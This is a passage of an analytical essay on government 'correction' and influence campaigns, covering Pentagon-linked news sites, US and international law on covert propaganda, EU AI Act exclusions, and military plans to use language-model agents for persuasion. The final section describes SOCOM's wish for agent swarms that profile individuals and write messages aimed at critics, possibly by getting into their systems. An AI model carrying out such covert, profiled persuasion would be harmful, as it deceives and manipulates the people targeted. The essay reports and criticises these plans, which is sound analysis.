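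The evidence for La Tilde is more direct but rests on one unnamed source. A defence official told Biddle that the site belongs to Special Operations Command South, which runs special forces missions in Latin America and the Caribbean. The command's spokesman replied with the text of the site's About page and declined to say more. U.S. Southern Command, which is responsible for the wider region, said it "does not fund, operate, or have any official association with La Tilde". The official's claim and Southern Command's denial could both be true if the special operations command runs the site separately.

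### Scoring the sites

The five questions that separate correction from influence operations give different results for different parts of this history.

| | Accurate? | Sponsor named where readers see the message? | Real support? | Corrects errors that favour the sponsor? | Gives reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sites | Mixed | On the sites | No known fakery | No sign of it | Partly |
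| Fake accounts exposed in 2022 | Mixed | No | No | No sign of it | Partly |
| Entorno Diario | Statements mostly, implications often not | Not clearly | Yes, with paid reach | No | Partly |
| Al-Fassel and Pishtaz News | Mixed | Rarely | Unclear | No sign of it | Partly |
| La Tilde | Unaudited | No | Unknown | No sign of it | Unclear |

The fake accounts are the clearest case of an influence operation, because inventing supporters is enough to make a campaign one. This is true even though some of the accounts linked to sites with honest About pages.

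Entorno Diario is the hardest to judge. It used real advertising and mostly true statements, and it gave readers sources they could check. But millions of people saw only its promoted posts, and even users who tried to investigate them did not learn who was paying. The sponsor was in effect hidden from that audience, so the promoted posts were an influence operation. Naming the US military in each post would have turned most of the campaign into one-sided public diplomacy, but the article about the hospital would still have implied a cause that its facts did not support.

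Al-Fassel and Pishtaz News fail the disclosure test for the same reason, and some of their material was not meant to inform anyone. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Pishtaz News told Iranian forces in Farsi, "You will be systematically annihilated", and asked why they were still fighting for commanders who had sent their own families abroad. Threatening enemy troops and urging them to desert is a traditional use of psychological operations, but the account's stated purpose was to investigate overlooked news.

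## What United States law permits

The American government can send the same message to foreigners under three different titles of the U.S. Code. Title 22 covers public diplomacy, Title 10 covers the armed forces, and Title 50 covers covert action, in which the government tries to influence conditions abroad while hiding its role. The titles differ on who must approve a message, who in Congress must be told about it and whether the government may hide its role, but they contain very little on whether the message must be true.

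### One message from three senders

Suppose a rumour spreads among Farsi speakers that American aircraft have bombed a dam above an Iranian city. The US government has a satellite photograph that proves the dam is undamaged, and it wants to tell people, "The dam is intact. We took this photograph this morning."

A US embassy could post the message under Title 22. The United States has no embassy in Iran, so an embassy in a neighbouring country would post it. The main authority is the Smith-Mundt Act of 1948, which U.S. Congress' *Public Law 112-239* (2012) amended. Under the act, the State Department may spend public diplomacy money on information for foreign audiences about the United States and its policies, using any medium, including social media and "other direct or indirect means of communication". The department's own officials can approve the post, and the act does not require them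 to tell Congress about it.

A PSYOP unit would work under Title 10 of the U.S. Code. The commander responsible for the region approves a plan, and the unit then writes messages that fit it. Under section 398, the Secretary of Defense must notify the armed services and appropriations committees in writing within 48 hours after a new plan goes into effect or an existing one changes in scope. The notice describes the plan's objectives, audience, tactics, cost, duration and desired outcome. The committees may therefore learn of a new plan after it has started, and they need not be told separately about the dam message if it fits an existing plan. They also receive an annual report listing every plan.

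An intelligence agency that wanted to hide the American role in such a campaign would need the president's approval. *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, section 3093 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, requires the president to determine in a written "finding" that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency, the president may put the finding in writing up to 48 hours after the decision. The finding must name every agency significantly involved and specify whether third parties will help. It cannot approve an action that has already happened or one that would violate the Constitution or a federal statute.

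The president must normally report the finding to the two congressional intelligence committees before the action begins. In extraordinary circumstances he may tell only eight senior members of Congress, but he must explain why in writing, and after 180 days he must either inform the full committees or explain again why he cannot. If he gives no advance notice, he must inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. These rules are stricter than earlier practice, when notifications were oral and often cursory, according to observers quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2019).

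| Sender | Who approves the message about the dam? | Who in Congress must hear about it? | May it be unsigned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embassy | State Department officials | Nobody, for a single post | Doubtful, if the aim is to hide the American role |
| PSYOP unit | Regional commander, through a plan. If secret, also the president or the Secretary of Defense | Defence committees, within 48 hours after a new plan begins | Yes, under certain conditions |
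| Intelligence agency | President | Intelligence committees, normally in advance | Yes |

The embassy's case is uncertain because "indirect means" could include paying a local influencer to post the photograph, which is close to what Rubio's March 2026 cable recommended. Title 22 does not clearly require the influencer to name the sponsor. But the definition of covert action applies to the whole government. If the embassy meant to influence politics in Iran and hide its role, it would need a presidential finding unless the payment counted as a "traditional diplomatic" activity. That exception would be harder to claim the more the post resembled part of a secret campaign.

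### How the military can hide its role without a finding

The legal definition of covert action has several exceptions, including one for "traditional diplomatic or military activities". Dropping leaflets on enemy troops is clearly a traditional military activity. It was less clear whether the exception also covered fake news sites or anonymous accounts aimed at civilians in peacetime.

Section 1631 of the defence authorisation act for 2020, which Congress passed in December 2019, affirms that the Secretary of Defense may conduct secret operations "in the information environment". It classifies them as traditional military activities, so they need no presidential finding. The text appears as a note to the U.S. Code section titled *Principal Information Operations Advisor*.

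To qualify, an operation needs authorisation from the president or the Secretary of Defense and must serve one of four purposes:

- carrying out a military plan that either of them has approved;
- defending the United States, its allies or its interests against attacks or malicious influence;
- supporting American forces in hostilities or other operations;
- supporting operations short of hostilities, for purposes that include "influence" itself.

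The last purpose is so broad that a secret campaign to change foreign opinion could qualify largely because of that aim. The definition also describes secrecy in almost the same words as the definition of covert action. In both, the government intends that its activity or role "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly". An unsigned message about the dam could therefore look the same to Iranian readers whether it came from the CIA or the Army, but only the CIA would need the president's signature to send it.

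Lawfare's analysis compares the section to the earlier legal framework for military hacking. Congress had already classified secret military operations in cyberspace, including some information operations, as traditional military activities under another section of the U.S. Code, and it then extended the same approach to influence operations.

There is a good argument for this arrangement, since a unit trying to persuade enemy soldiers to surrender may have only hours to act, and a president cannot approve every broadcast. The military must also brief the defence committees every quarter on its significant operations, including all secret ones in the information environment. Congress added that nothing in section 1631 expands the Secretary's authority, so supporters can describe the section as a clarification.

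Exposure of a secret campaign can do as much diplomatic damage when the military runs it as when an intelligence agency does. Under Title 50, a foreseeable risk of serious diplomatic damage is one reason to notify Congress of a new step in a covert action. Section 398 has no equivalent provision, although the military's secret campaign against China's vaccine ran this risk in the Philippines. The argument that the military must act quickly is convincing on a battlefield but much weaker for a peacetime campaign that takes months to plan, yet Section 1631 treats both alike.

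Working through other governments raises a similar problem. *The U.S. Military Is Helping Arab Dictatorships Run Psyops* (Petti, 2025) describes leaked documents about a secret American-led coalition that includes Israel, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and several other Arab states. U.S. Central Command officers led meetings on information operations to counter Iran's image as the protector of the Palestinians and promote a story of "regional prosperity and cooperation". If a partner government published the message about the dam as its own, readers would see a real sponsor but not the American role. A presidential finding would have to disclose that an outsider was taking part. The notice for a military plan has to describe the personnel who support the operation, but that description might not reveal the partner's role.

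### Keeping the messages away from Americans

American law protects citizens from government propaganda much more firmly than it protects foreigners. Since 1951, Congress has barred agencies from spending money on unauthorised "publicity or propaganda" at home. According to Protect Democracy (2026), an American advocacy group, the current ban also covers private contractors, and violations can lead to the removal of officials or criminal penalties.

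In the 1980s, the State Department's Office of Public Diplomacy for Latin America and the Caribbean prepared and distributed some material that violated the ban, according to GAO, Congress's audit agency.

Section 2241a of Title 10 of the U.S. Code bars the Pentagon from spending money on publicity or propaganda "within the United States" unless a law specifically authorises it. Since December 2022, section 398 of the same title has also barred secret psychological operations designed to influence American politics, policies or media, or the opinions of "United States persons". Title 50 similarly prohibits covert action intended to influence American politics or public opinion.

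Since 2 July 2013, the 2012 amendment to the Smith-Mundt Act has allowed the State Department and state broadcasters to provide their foreign programmes to Americans who ask for them, according to *Facts About Smith-Mundt Modernization* by USAGM, the parent agency of VOA. The law previously barred them from distributing these programmes in the United States, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Public Diplomacy* explains. Congress specified that this part of the law applies to no other agency, so it did not loosen the Pentagon's restrictions. The State Department and state broadcasters still may not use their funds to influence American opinion, though people often misunderstand the amendment as having legalised government propaganda at home. The Intercept, for example, wrote that the ban on the State Department "was overturned in 2013", when Congress had lifted only the ban on access.

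These restrictions are hard to maintain online because Americans can visit websites meant for foreign audiences. Al-Fassel and Pishtaz News mark their English pages as British English in their web addresses. Revie found the same practice on the Pentagon's earlier sites and attributed it to a wish to avoid any suggestion that the sites were aimed at Americans. The label does not keep Americans out. In March 2026 a user of FreeRepublic, a conservative American message board, posted an Al-Fassel story there about the collapse of Iran's alliances on the day it appeared. Several entries in Grokipedia, an online encyclopaedia from the company behind Grok, also cite Al-Fassel.

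None of this necessarily breaks the law, because the bans depend mostly on the sender's purpose, and a reader who reposts an article does not use Pentagon money to do so. Guidelines from USAGM (2019) describe a similar rule for broadcasters, who may use the internet and social media even though Americans will see what they publish, but may not try "to develop audiences within the United States".

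Accidental exposure can still be large. If one percent of the 67 million views that DiResta counted for posts by the Pentagon-linked network came from Americans, that would be 670,000 views. The message about the dam would also reach many Iranian Americans, since they read Farsi and may follow the same accounts as people in Iran. A strict ban on reaching them would make it nearly impossible to address Iranians online.

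A rule about purpose is therefore reasonable, but outsiders cannot easily check whether it is followed. Advertisements leave better evidence than articles because an advertiser can usually choose which countries will see a post. An inspector with access to those settings could see whether a contractor had excluded the United States. The Pentagon's information operations adviser, who already has to limit Americans' exposure to such messages, would be the natural official to order this check.

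### No general duty to be accurate

Suppose the American aircraft did hit the dam and the photograph is a month old. The statutes that authorise the embassy, the PSYOP unit and the intelligence agency would not specifically forbid them from telling Iranians, "The dam is intact." The 48-hour notice to Congress need not cover the accuracy of a plan's messages, although a description of its tactics might reveal an intention to deceive. A presidential finding has to be lawful, but that requirement would rule out the lie only if some other law forbade it.

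State broadcasting is the exception. Section 6202 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code, *Standards and principles*, requires American international broadcasts to include news that is "consistently reliable and authoritative, accurate, objective, and comprehensive". If VOA's Persian service reported on the dam, it would have to report the damage. Congress created an advisory board in 2020 to ensure that the agency's chief executive respects journalists' independence and that broadcasters meet professional standards, according to the International Broadcasting Advisory Board's *Editorial Independence Guidance Document* (2025).

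Even this standard can conflict with another requirement in the same section, that broadcasts be "consistent with the broad foreign policy objectives of the United States". VOA partly addresses this by presenting the government's views in editorials, separate from the news. But an accurate report that American bombs had damaged a dam could still hurt American policy in the short term. Congress reasoned in the text of the law that VOA serves the country's long-term interests only if it wins listeners' respect.

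The standard also covers a shrinking share of American messages, because VOA has lost most of its language services and the Army is rebuilding its psychological operations.

Pentagon policy goes somewhat further than the statutes but does not fill the gap. The Washington Post reported in 2022 that policy and doctrine discouraged the military from spreading falsehoods, but that no specific rule required psychological operations to be truthful. Officials told the newspaper that messages were generally supposed to stick to facts, although the military sometimes used fiction and satire. The vaccine campaign shows that this expectation gave little protection in practice.

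The policy is also changing. When Hegseth restored the name "psychological operations" in December 2025, the Department of War memorandum ordered officials to revise the June 2016 instruction that governs the work. The revision must be consistent with the new terminology, but the memorandum does not mention accuracy. The military could add a truth rule at the same time, but the order does not require one.

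According to Petti, Central Command states publicly that its operations, including "countering disinformation", comply with American law and department policy. That may well be correct, but a campaign could comply with both and still mislead people.

Congress has a reason not to impose a blanket accuracy rule. Armies have always deceived their enemies, and some deceptions save lives, such as the CIA's false story about the downed airman in Iran. But that argument applies to enemy forces during an operation. It does not justify exempting a peacetime news site for Bolivian or Filipino civilians from a legal duty to be accurate.

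### Spending and pending rules

The Pentagon asked Congress for more than $209 million for military information support operations in fiscal year 2026, according to Petti. That is equal to about two percent of the $9.7 billion that Special Operations Command had for operations and maintenance that year. *Special Operations Budget Increase Request Follows Successes*, from SOAA, an association of special operations veterans and supporters, reports that the command requested $10.9 billion for operations and maintenance in 2027, about 12 percent more. That budget covers much more than persuasion, so the increase is not evidence that spending on military information support operations will rise by 12 percent.

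The defence authorisation act for 2026 includes a subtitle on AI, which the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) summarises. Another provision, which concerns influence more directly, gave the defence department until 31 March 2026 to define "cognitive warfare", a loose term for efforts to affect how an adversary's people think and decide. No public definition had appeared by early September, according to Small Wars Journal's *Cognitive Warfare Runs on Data* (2026). The essay argues that the definition should centre on the use of personal data to profile people on a large scale, because this separates cognitive warfare from ordinary propaganda.

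That choice could affect which programmes the definition covers. A definition based on profiling would cover a programme that sends each Iranian a different true fact about the dam, chosen from data about that person, but not one that sends everyone the same false leaflet. A definition based on deception would cover only the leaflet.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill for the 2027 fiscal year, *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would go further. It has sections on a cognitive warfare strategy, a report on emerging technology and cognitive warfare, and notification of sensitive military operations. The committee reported the bill in June 2026, and it was not yet law in early December. If Congress adopts the strategy section before the department publishes its definition of cognitive warfare, the military will start writing the strategy without a public definition.

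Existing notice rules may also fit AI poorly. Section 398 applies to plans, however many messages each one produces, so a plan under which a language model held a million conversations could trigger the same single notice as a leaflet drop. The committees would also have no text to read in advance, because the model would write each reply during the conversation.

### France's published limits

France has taken a different approach by publishing part of its military doctrine on online influence warfare, or *lutte informatique d'influence*. Florence Parly, then the minister for the armed forces, presented the doctrine in October 2021. It covers detecting and countering hostile information campaigns, supporting the military's own communication, gathering intelligence and deceiving adversaries.

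The doctrine confines these operations to military activity outside French territory and places them under international law. Parly added that the armed forces would not use information operations to destabilise a foreign state, for example by targeting its elections. American law also has protecting the public at home as a central aim, but its statutes on PSYOP and covert action contain no equivalent to Parly's promise about elections, which protects foreigners.

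The French limits are also weaker because a ministry can rewrite its own doctrine, while only Congress can repeal the American reporting requirements. Still, there was reason to put the French limits in writing. In December 2020, ten months before Parly's announcement, Facebook removed fake accounts aimed at African countries, including the Central African Republic and Mali, and linked them to people associated with the French military. Journalists and platforms can compare a promise not to interfere in elections with what they find, which makes it easier to judge than a promise to follow the law.

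## International law and the law of the receiving country

American law on propaganda mostly protects Americans, so foreign audiences of an American campaign have to rely on international law and the laws of their own country. International law contains no general duty to tell foreign publics the truth. Its most relevant rule forbids one state to intervene in another's affairs, and whether a campaign breaks that rule depends on whether it is coercive, not on whether it is accurate.

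### The rule against intervention

The leading case on prohibited intervention is *Nicaragua v. United States*, which the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, decided in 1986. The United States had armed and trained the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government, and had mined Nicaraguan ports. The judges held that a prohibited intervention concerns a matter that a state may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy, and uses coercion to affect the decision. They wrote that coercion "defines, and indeed forms the very essence of" prohibited intervention.

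Most correction programmes with a security purpose concern matters a state may decide for itself, such as whether to host a foreign base or buy a rival's vaccine. The limits of this category are unclear. Smulders (2026) points out in a Leiden doctoral thesis, *International law and the challenge of disinformation*, that international law now touches almost every subject, so few matters are purely domestic. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic has proposed that a matter still qualifies if the state has any discretion over it. If he is right, the legality of nearly every campaign depends on whether it is coercive.

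The Court did not say how much pressure amounts to coercion, but it treated force and support for armed rebels as obvious cases. It declined to treat American aid cuts, a smaller sugar quota and a trade embargo as breaches of the rule, which suggests that a leaflet would rarely be one. It also found that no state may intervene because another has chosen a particular ideology. A sponsor therefore cannot excuse coercion by proving that the beliefs it wants to change are false.

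### Whether persuasion can coerce

The narrow view relies on the difference between persuading people and taking their choice away. Its best-known statement is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), in which experts working with a NATO-affiliated centre in Estonia set out how international law applies to cyber operations. Smulders quotes their conclusion that propaganda "is generally not a violation of sovereignty". Sovereignty is a separate rule that protects a state's territory and government functions, and another state can breach it without coercion. The experts made an exception under the intervention rule for propaganda designed to incite civil unrest.

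The entry *Prohibition of intervention* in the CCDCOE's online guide for lawyers describes two readings of coercion. The first requires pressure that could make a state change its behaviour. Under the second, coercion depends on whether a state has lost control over a protected matter, which resembles the "control model" in Milanovic's *Revisiting Coercion as an Element of Prohibited Intervention in International Law* (2023). Under both readings, persuasion or propaganda alone is not enough, and the sponsor must also intend to coerce.

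Several governments define coercion narrowly. Canada's official position, which CCDCOE reproduces, distinguishes it from public diplomacy, criticism, persuasion and propaganda. Denmark says that persuasion and public diplomacy do not amount to coercion, and Germany requires that a state's will be "manifestly bent". These governments all practise public diplomacy, so they have an interest in keeping the rule narrow. But international custom comes largely from what states do and accept as law, so their positions are also evidence of what the law is.

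Critics reply that deception is not clearly coercive or non-coercive. A voter who acts on a forged document has made a choice, but the forger has controlled part of it. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to US Cyber Command, has compared covert deception of this kind to fraud. Smulders argues that disinformation can coerce because it gets around the audience's own decision-making. Wheatley counts state activity as coercive if it aims to leave the target no choice but to do what the outside power wants, and considers some cyber propaganda to meet that test.

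Austria went further than most governments in an April 2024 position paper, which Smulders quotes. It would consider it a prohibited intervention if a state spread disinformation about corruption in another country's government and this caused the government to resign.

The wider reading faces two good objections. First, Michael Schmitt, who led the work on the Tallinn Manual, points out that many states have spread propaganda, both true and untrue, during foreign elections, which makes it hard to show that customary law forbids it. Second, a broad ban would help governments that want to silence critics. China and Russia already claim wide control over information inside their borders and cite foreign disinformation as a reason. If misleading foreign speech counted as intervention, each government would be the first to judge which foreign speech had misled its citizens.

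Jens Ohlin, an American law professor, wrote that it was "genuinely unclear" whether Russia's interference in the 2016 American election should count as coercive, and he looked for a different rule. In *The Promise of Self-Determination* (2020) he argues that election interference violates a people's right to determine its own political future. This argument avoids the question of coercion but needs some limit, because an honest foreign newspaper editorial may also aim to change an election. It is most convincing when outsiders pose as members of the people who are deciding. On Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, Philipp Rothkirch has argued for relying on the right to self-determination as set out in human rights treaties.

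Milanovic and Schmitt (2020), in *Cyber Attacks and Cyber (Mis)information Operations During a Pandemic*, consider a state that falsely announces that a hospital abroad has stopped taking Covid-19 patients. They regard this as coercive if the lie is meant to make part of the other country's crisis plan fail and succeeds. They are less sure that it is coercive to falsely claim a government should relax its health measures, because the government can still manage the epidemic.

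Milanovic and Schmitt also consider lies that persuade people to swallow something harmful. Such lies would violate the sovereignty of the country where people fell ill, and could amount to a use of force if they caused enough deaths directly enough. The British government, however, denies that sovereignty is a separate rule that a state can break.

More than 100 international lawyers signed *The Oxford Statement on International Law Protections in Cyberspace*, published by the Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict. It defines information operations so broadly that any digital effort to change attitudes qualifies, including an honest one. But it forbids them only when they break an existing rule, such as non-intervention or a human right. The statement is not binding on states and does not settle what counts as coercion.

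### Three versions of one campaign

Suppose country B will soon hold a referendum on closing country A's military base. Many people in B believe that A stores chemical weapons there, although international inspectors have searched the base and found none.

In the signed version, A's embassy publishes the inspectors' report under its own name. None of the theories above makes this unlawful, because voters can still close the base for any reason they like. Diplomats also have a duty under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations (1961) not to interfere in the internal affairs of the receiving country, and the treaty does not mention coercion. Publishing a report about A's own base should be safe, but telling people how to vote would be riskier.

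In the version where the report is true but its source is hidden, A spreads the same report through fake accounts posing as citizens of B. On the narrow view, this is still persuasion, so the intervention rule permits it. Ohlin's argument suggests the opposite, because A's operators are taking part in B's decision while posing as members of its public.

The operators' location can also matter, because the Tallinn experts thought that a state violates another's sovereignty if its agents conduct a cyber operation while physically in that country. Smulders applies this to disinformation that foreign agents produce or finance while in the country, but the experts' reasoning is about the agents' presence, so it might also apply to true messages.

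In the hidden false version, A's invented citizens circulate forged evidence that the politicians who want to close the base take bribes from a rival power. CCDCOE's *Scenario 01*, a worked example of election interference, treats spreading "alternative facts" as mere propaganda, not a breach of sovereignty. Corn and Smulders would see a stronger case for coercion, and so would Austria if the forgery brought down B's government. If the accounts gave voters the wrong date for the referendum, even a supporter of the narrow view should object, because the lie would keep people from voting rather than change their minds.

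The disputed cases involve hidden campaigns, which are also the hardest to prove. Under the rules that Milanovic and Schmitt describe, a state is responsible for what a private company does on its instructions or under its direction or control. But B would need evidence that the company was acting for the state, and governments hide these campaigns partly to keep anyone from finding such evidence.

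### Older rules against hostile propaganda

States have tried several times to write more specific rules.

| Instrument | What it asks of states | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcasting convention, 1936 | Stop knowingly false broadcasts that harm international understanding, and correct errors | Remaining parties, including Russia with reservations, but not the United States, China, Iran or Israel |
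| Convention on the International Right of Correction, 1952 | Pass another government's correction of a false news report to the local press | A small group that includes France, but not the United States, Russia or China |
| Friendly Relations Declaration, 1970 | Do not intervene, and do not spread propaganda for wars of aggression | Nobody as a text, but the ban on intervention binds every state as custom |
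| Declaration on non-intervention, 1981 | Do not use hostile propaganda to intervene or interfere | Nobody |

The League of Nations treaty of 1936 on the peaceful use of broadcasting comes closest to imposing a duty of accuracy. Its parties promise to stop broadcasts likely to harm international understanding through statements that those responsible know, or ought to know, are incorrect. They must correct such errors "at the earliest possible moment by the most effective means", even if the mistake comes to light only after the broadcast. In a crisis they must check the accuracy of what they transmit about international relations. The convention requires each government to correct its own false statements, whereas a modern correction programme targets false claims made by others.

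The convention came into force in 1938 and is still in force. The United Nations' status list shows that the Netherlands, France, Australia and the United Kingdom withdrew between 1982 and 1985, while the Soviet Union, Hungary, Mongolia and Afghanistan joined. France said the treaty seemed incompatible with its new broadcasting law. The Soviet Union refused to accept compulsory settlement of disputes and reserved the right to take any measures to protect its interests. Russia therefore has a formal duty to correct false broadcasts, but another party cannot take it to court over one without its consent. It is also unclear whether a treaty about broadcasting covers a website that imitates a newspaper.

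General Assembly declarations are not treaties, but they can be evidence of customary international law. The United States voted for a declaration against intervention in 1965 but called it "only a statement of political intention". When the Assembly repeated its main points in the Friendly Relations Declaration of 1970, American representatives made no such statement, and the International Court of Justice later relied on the 1970 text as evidence of customary law. The United States and most Western governments opposed the 1981 declaration, so it is weak evidence of customary law.

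The 1981 text also has no truth test. It condemns any "defamatory campaign, vilification or hostile propaganda" meant to interfere, so a government could invoke it against an accurate report on its prisons. Iran's armed forces used language very similar to the 1981 text in 2020, when they claimed a right to develop the national information system without outside intervention.

### What human rights law adds

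The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) protects everyone's freedom to seek and receive information "regardless of frontiers", which is the strongest legal support for honest correction. An Iranian has a right to read a foreign report that an Iranian newspaper may not print, and Iran, as a party to the covenant, has to justify blocking it. But the right belongs to the reader, and it does not give a foreign government a right to run a campaign or make it lawful to hide who sponsors one.

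The same right also limits lying by governments. Milanovic and Schmitt argue that officials who systematically spread falsehoods may be denying people access to accurate information, especially if they also suppress the truth. They see no meaningful legal or moral difference between a state misinforming its own citizens and misinforming foreigners. UN experts on economic and social rights have said that states must not intentionally misrepresent health information.

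Human rights treaties mainly protect people within a state's jurisdiction, which makes them hard to apply to operations abroad. In *Bankovic* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights held that bombing people outside a state's control did not bring them under the European Convention. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, takes a broader view and includes people whose right to life a state's activities affect directly and foreseeably. Milanovic accepts that the treaties restrict harmful operations abroad, while Schmitt prefers to decide case by case.

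These disagreements would affect any claim by a Filipino who refused a vaccine because of the Pentagon's hidden campaign and then fell ill. The United States has ratified the 1966 covenant but denies that it applies abroad, and it has never ratified the separate covenant that contains the right to health. The claimant would also have to show that the posts changed their decision and caused their illness.

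International law lets states limit freedom of expression for security reasons, but not freedom of thought or opinion. The Human Rights Committee has said that states may not coerce people into holding or abandoning an opinion. A correction that a government signs clearly respects that rule. It is less clear whether a message that exploits someone's private profile to bypass their judgement would violate it, since the person feels no pressure.

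The covenant also requires states to prohibit "any propaganda for war" by law. The committee reads this as covering propaganda for wars that violate the UN Charter. The United States entered a reservation to the article to protect free speech, and China has signed the covenant but not ratified it. The ban is hardest to apply when a government regards its case for war as correcting false beliefs, as the American government did over Iraq's supposed weapons in 2003.

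### What changes in wartime

The law of armed conflict permits much that would be objectionable in peacetime. Armies may drop leaflets urging soldiers to surrender, and may deceive the enemy about their strength or plans. In *Propaganda in Armed Conflict*, Lettner quotes the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which permits ruses that mislead an enemy if they do not break another rule or abuse the enemy's trust in legal protection. A false radio message about an attack is lawful, for example, but pretending to surrender to kill the soldiers who come forward is not.

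This rule permits deception of an adversary. It offers little support for lying to civilians in a neutral country or for a peacetime campaign that a government merely describes as competition with a rival.

Persuasion can also be unlawful because of what it encourages. In 1983 the CIA produced a manual on psychological operations for the contras, which advised them to "neutralize" selected officials such as judges. In the Nicaragua case, the Court found that the United States had encouraged acts contrary to humanitarian law by distributing the manual, though it did not hold the United States responsible for everything the contras did.

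The First Additional Protocol prohibits threats of violence whose main purpose is to spread terror among civilians. The United States never ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon's law of war manual contains the same prohibition. Legality depends on the sender's purpose. An army's leaflet warning a town to evacuate before a real attack may be lawful even if it frightens people, and the protocol generally requires such warnings when an attack may affect civilians. The same leaflet would be unlawful if the army planned no attack and mainly wanted to cause panic.

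Soldiers have less protection than civilians from frightening messages, but no army may threaten to leave no survivors. Pishtaz News came close to this when it threatened to annihilate Iranian forces. But it also asked why they were still fighting, which implies that those who stopped would live, so the message was probably lawful. Civilians could read it too, but it addressed the troops.

### What receiving countries demand

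National laws are often stricter than international law because they can punish covert influence without proof of coercion. In 2017 the Australian prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, said that his government would not tolerate foreign influence that was "covert, coercive or corrupting". In 2018 Parliament made it a crime to act for a foreign government if any part of the conduct is covert, deceptive or threatening and the person aims, for example, to influence an Australian political process or the exercise of a democratic right. Intentional interference carries up to 20 years in prison.

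If B had Australia's law, A's embassy could openly publish the inspectors' report on the base, but a contractor who spread the same report before the referendum under the names of invented citizens could go to prison, even though the report was true.

Registration laws instead require people to disclose their foreign sponsor. The American Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 requires people who do political or publicity work for foreign governments in the United States to register and put a conspicuous notice on material they distribute. An "About" page that few readers open would be a poor substitute for that notice. In February 2025, however, Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under the act only for conduct resembling traditional espionage.

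Britain's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme began on 1 July 2025. It requires people and organisations to register arrangements to influence British politics at a foreign power's direction, with stricter rules for Russia and Iran.

These laws put most of the risk on local partners. Diplomats usually have immunity, but the influencers and academics whom Rubio told embassies to recruit do not. In Russia, where the authorities can label someone a foreign agent without proof of foreign funding, a partner who discloses the connection risks prosecution, and a registration law doesn't protect the public if people can't safely comply with it.

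The European Union has concentrated on advertising. Its regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since 10 October 2025, requires a label that names the sponsor and bars sponsors from outside the EU from buying advertisements about an election or referendum in the three months before it. If B were an EU member, A could still post the inspectors' report on its embassy's page but could not pay to promote it as part of the referendum campaign. Meta and Google stopped selling political advertisements in the EU before the rules took effect, so foreign sponsors, honest or not, have lost some of their most visible channels.

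### Exclusions in AI law

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban can apply to companies and authorities outside the EU if people use the system's output inside it.

But the act does not apply to systems that governments or companies use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A psychological operations unit could therefore use a manipulative chatbot on EU citizens without breaking the act, though it might break other laws. A foreign ministry using the same chatbot for cultural diplomacy would not be exempt. If a system serves both purposes, the act covers the civilian use.

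The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which governments began signing in September 2024, also excludes national defence. Its parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic processes. Each party agrees to protect people's ability to form opinions freely, but only as part of protecting its own democratic processes.

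A government that calls foreign beliefs a security threat gains a legal argument as well as a political one. If it can show that correcting those beliefs is purely a national security activity, the main European rules on AI manipulation may not apply to the AI system it uses.

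## What language models add to such programmes

The exclusions for military AI in European law matter here because armed forces have a use for AI in persuasion. The American military has asked industry for systems that would automate most of the work of persuading people, and a Chinese company has claimed to have one. Outsiders know much less about what either country has in operation.

### What the American military has asked for

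The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* quotes a 2025 list of technologies that U.S. Special Operations Command (SOCOM) hoped to buy within five to seven years. The list includes "agents", programs built on language models that carry out tasks with little human direction. Several agents, each with its own role, would work together "to increase the scale of influence operations". SOCOM wants them because, it says, online debate moves too fast for its own people, and an automated programme could "influence audiences in real time".

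SOCOM's public page of technology interests is a wish list, and much of what is on it may never exist. The page also includes disposable loudspeakers and holograms projected from space. SOCOM asks only for white papers (written proposals) in its *BAA for Advancement of Technologies for Use by Special Operations Forces*, a standing call to industry and universities with the same horizon of five to seven years.

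The Pentagon had made few preparations when SOCOM wrote the list. In July 2025 RAND's researchers, who had interviewed specialists and held a workshop on what users needed, reported that the department had no overall plan for using generative AI in influence work. Units were buying tools piecemeal, computing power and trained staff were in short supply, and users were unsure what they had authority to do. The researchers still wanted the services to make such tools a priority. They called AI "a tool, not the answer", because it mostly amplifies what influence staff can already do.

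*Artificial Intelligence and Military Information Support Operations in Strategic Competition* (2025), from the Joint Special Operations University, which trains special operations forces, is also a proposal, but it goes further. It urges those forces to build AI into their doctrine, including real-time analysis of public mood and tools for answering deepfakes (realistic fake videos or recordings).

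### What a model changes at each stage

Suppose country A sends flour to country B after a flood, and a rumour spreads in B that the flour makes women infertile. Laboratories in B have tested the flour and found nothing wrong, and A wants to correct the rumour.

A's staff would begin by reading the public debate. A language model can sort millions of posts in languages the staff don't speak and show whether people fear the flour itself or simply distrust A. *Channeling Augustus*, Yayboke's commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, proposes teams of agents that would map a foreign country's influential websites and accounts, check one another's choices and keep the map current for people to verify. Yayboke is also chief operating officer of FilterLabs.AI, so he has a professional interest in the subject. The map would still miss anyone who doesn't post, such as a mother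 who has stopped baking with the flour.

The next step is choosing whom to address. Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon official, said in The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* that ten years earlier he had grouped people by 10 or 20 variables, such as region, income and politics. Software can now build a profile of one person. A could use this to find people who believe the rumour, or the midwives they trust.

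SOCOM's list describes a different target, people who try to "counter or discredit our messages". The software would get into their "profiles, networks, and systems" and use what it found to write messages aimed at them. "Systems" might mean their computers, which would make this hacking as well as persuasion. In B, these critics might include a doctor who has found a batch of flour that really is contaminated, and the people running a correction programme need to learn what she knows far more than they need to change her mind.

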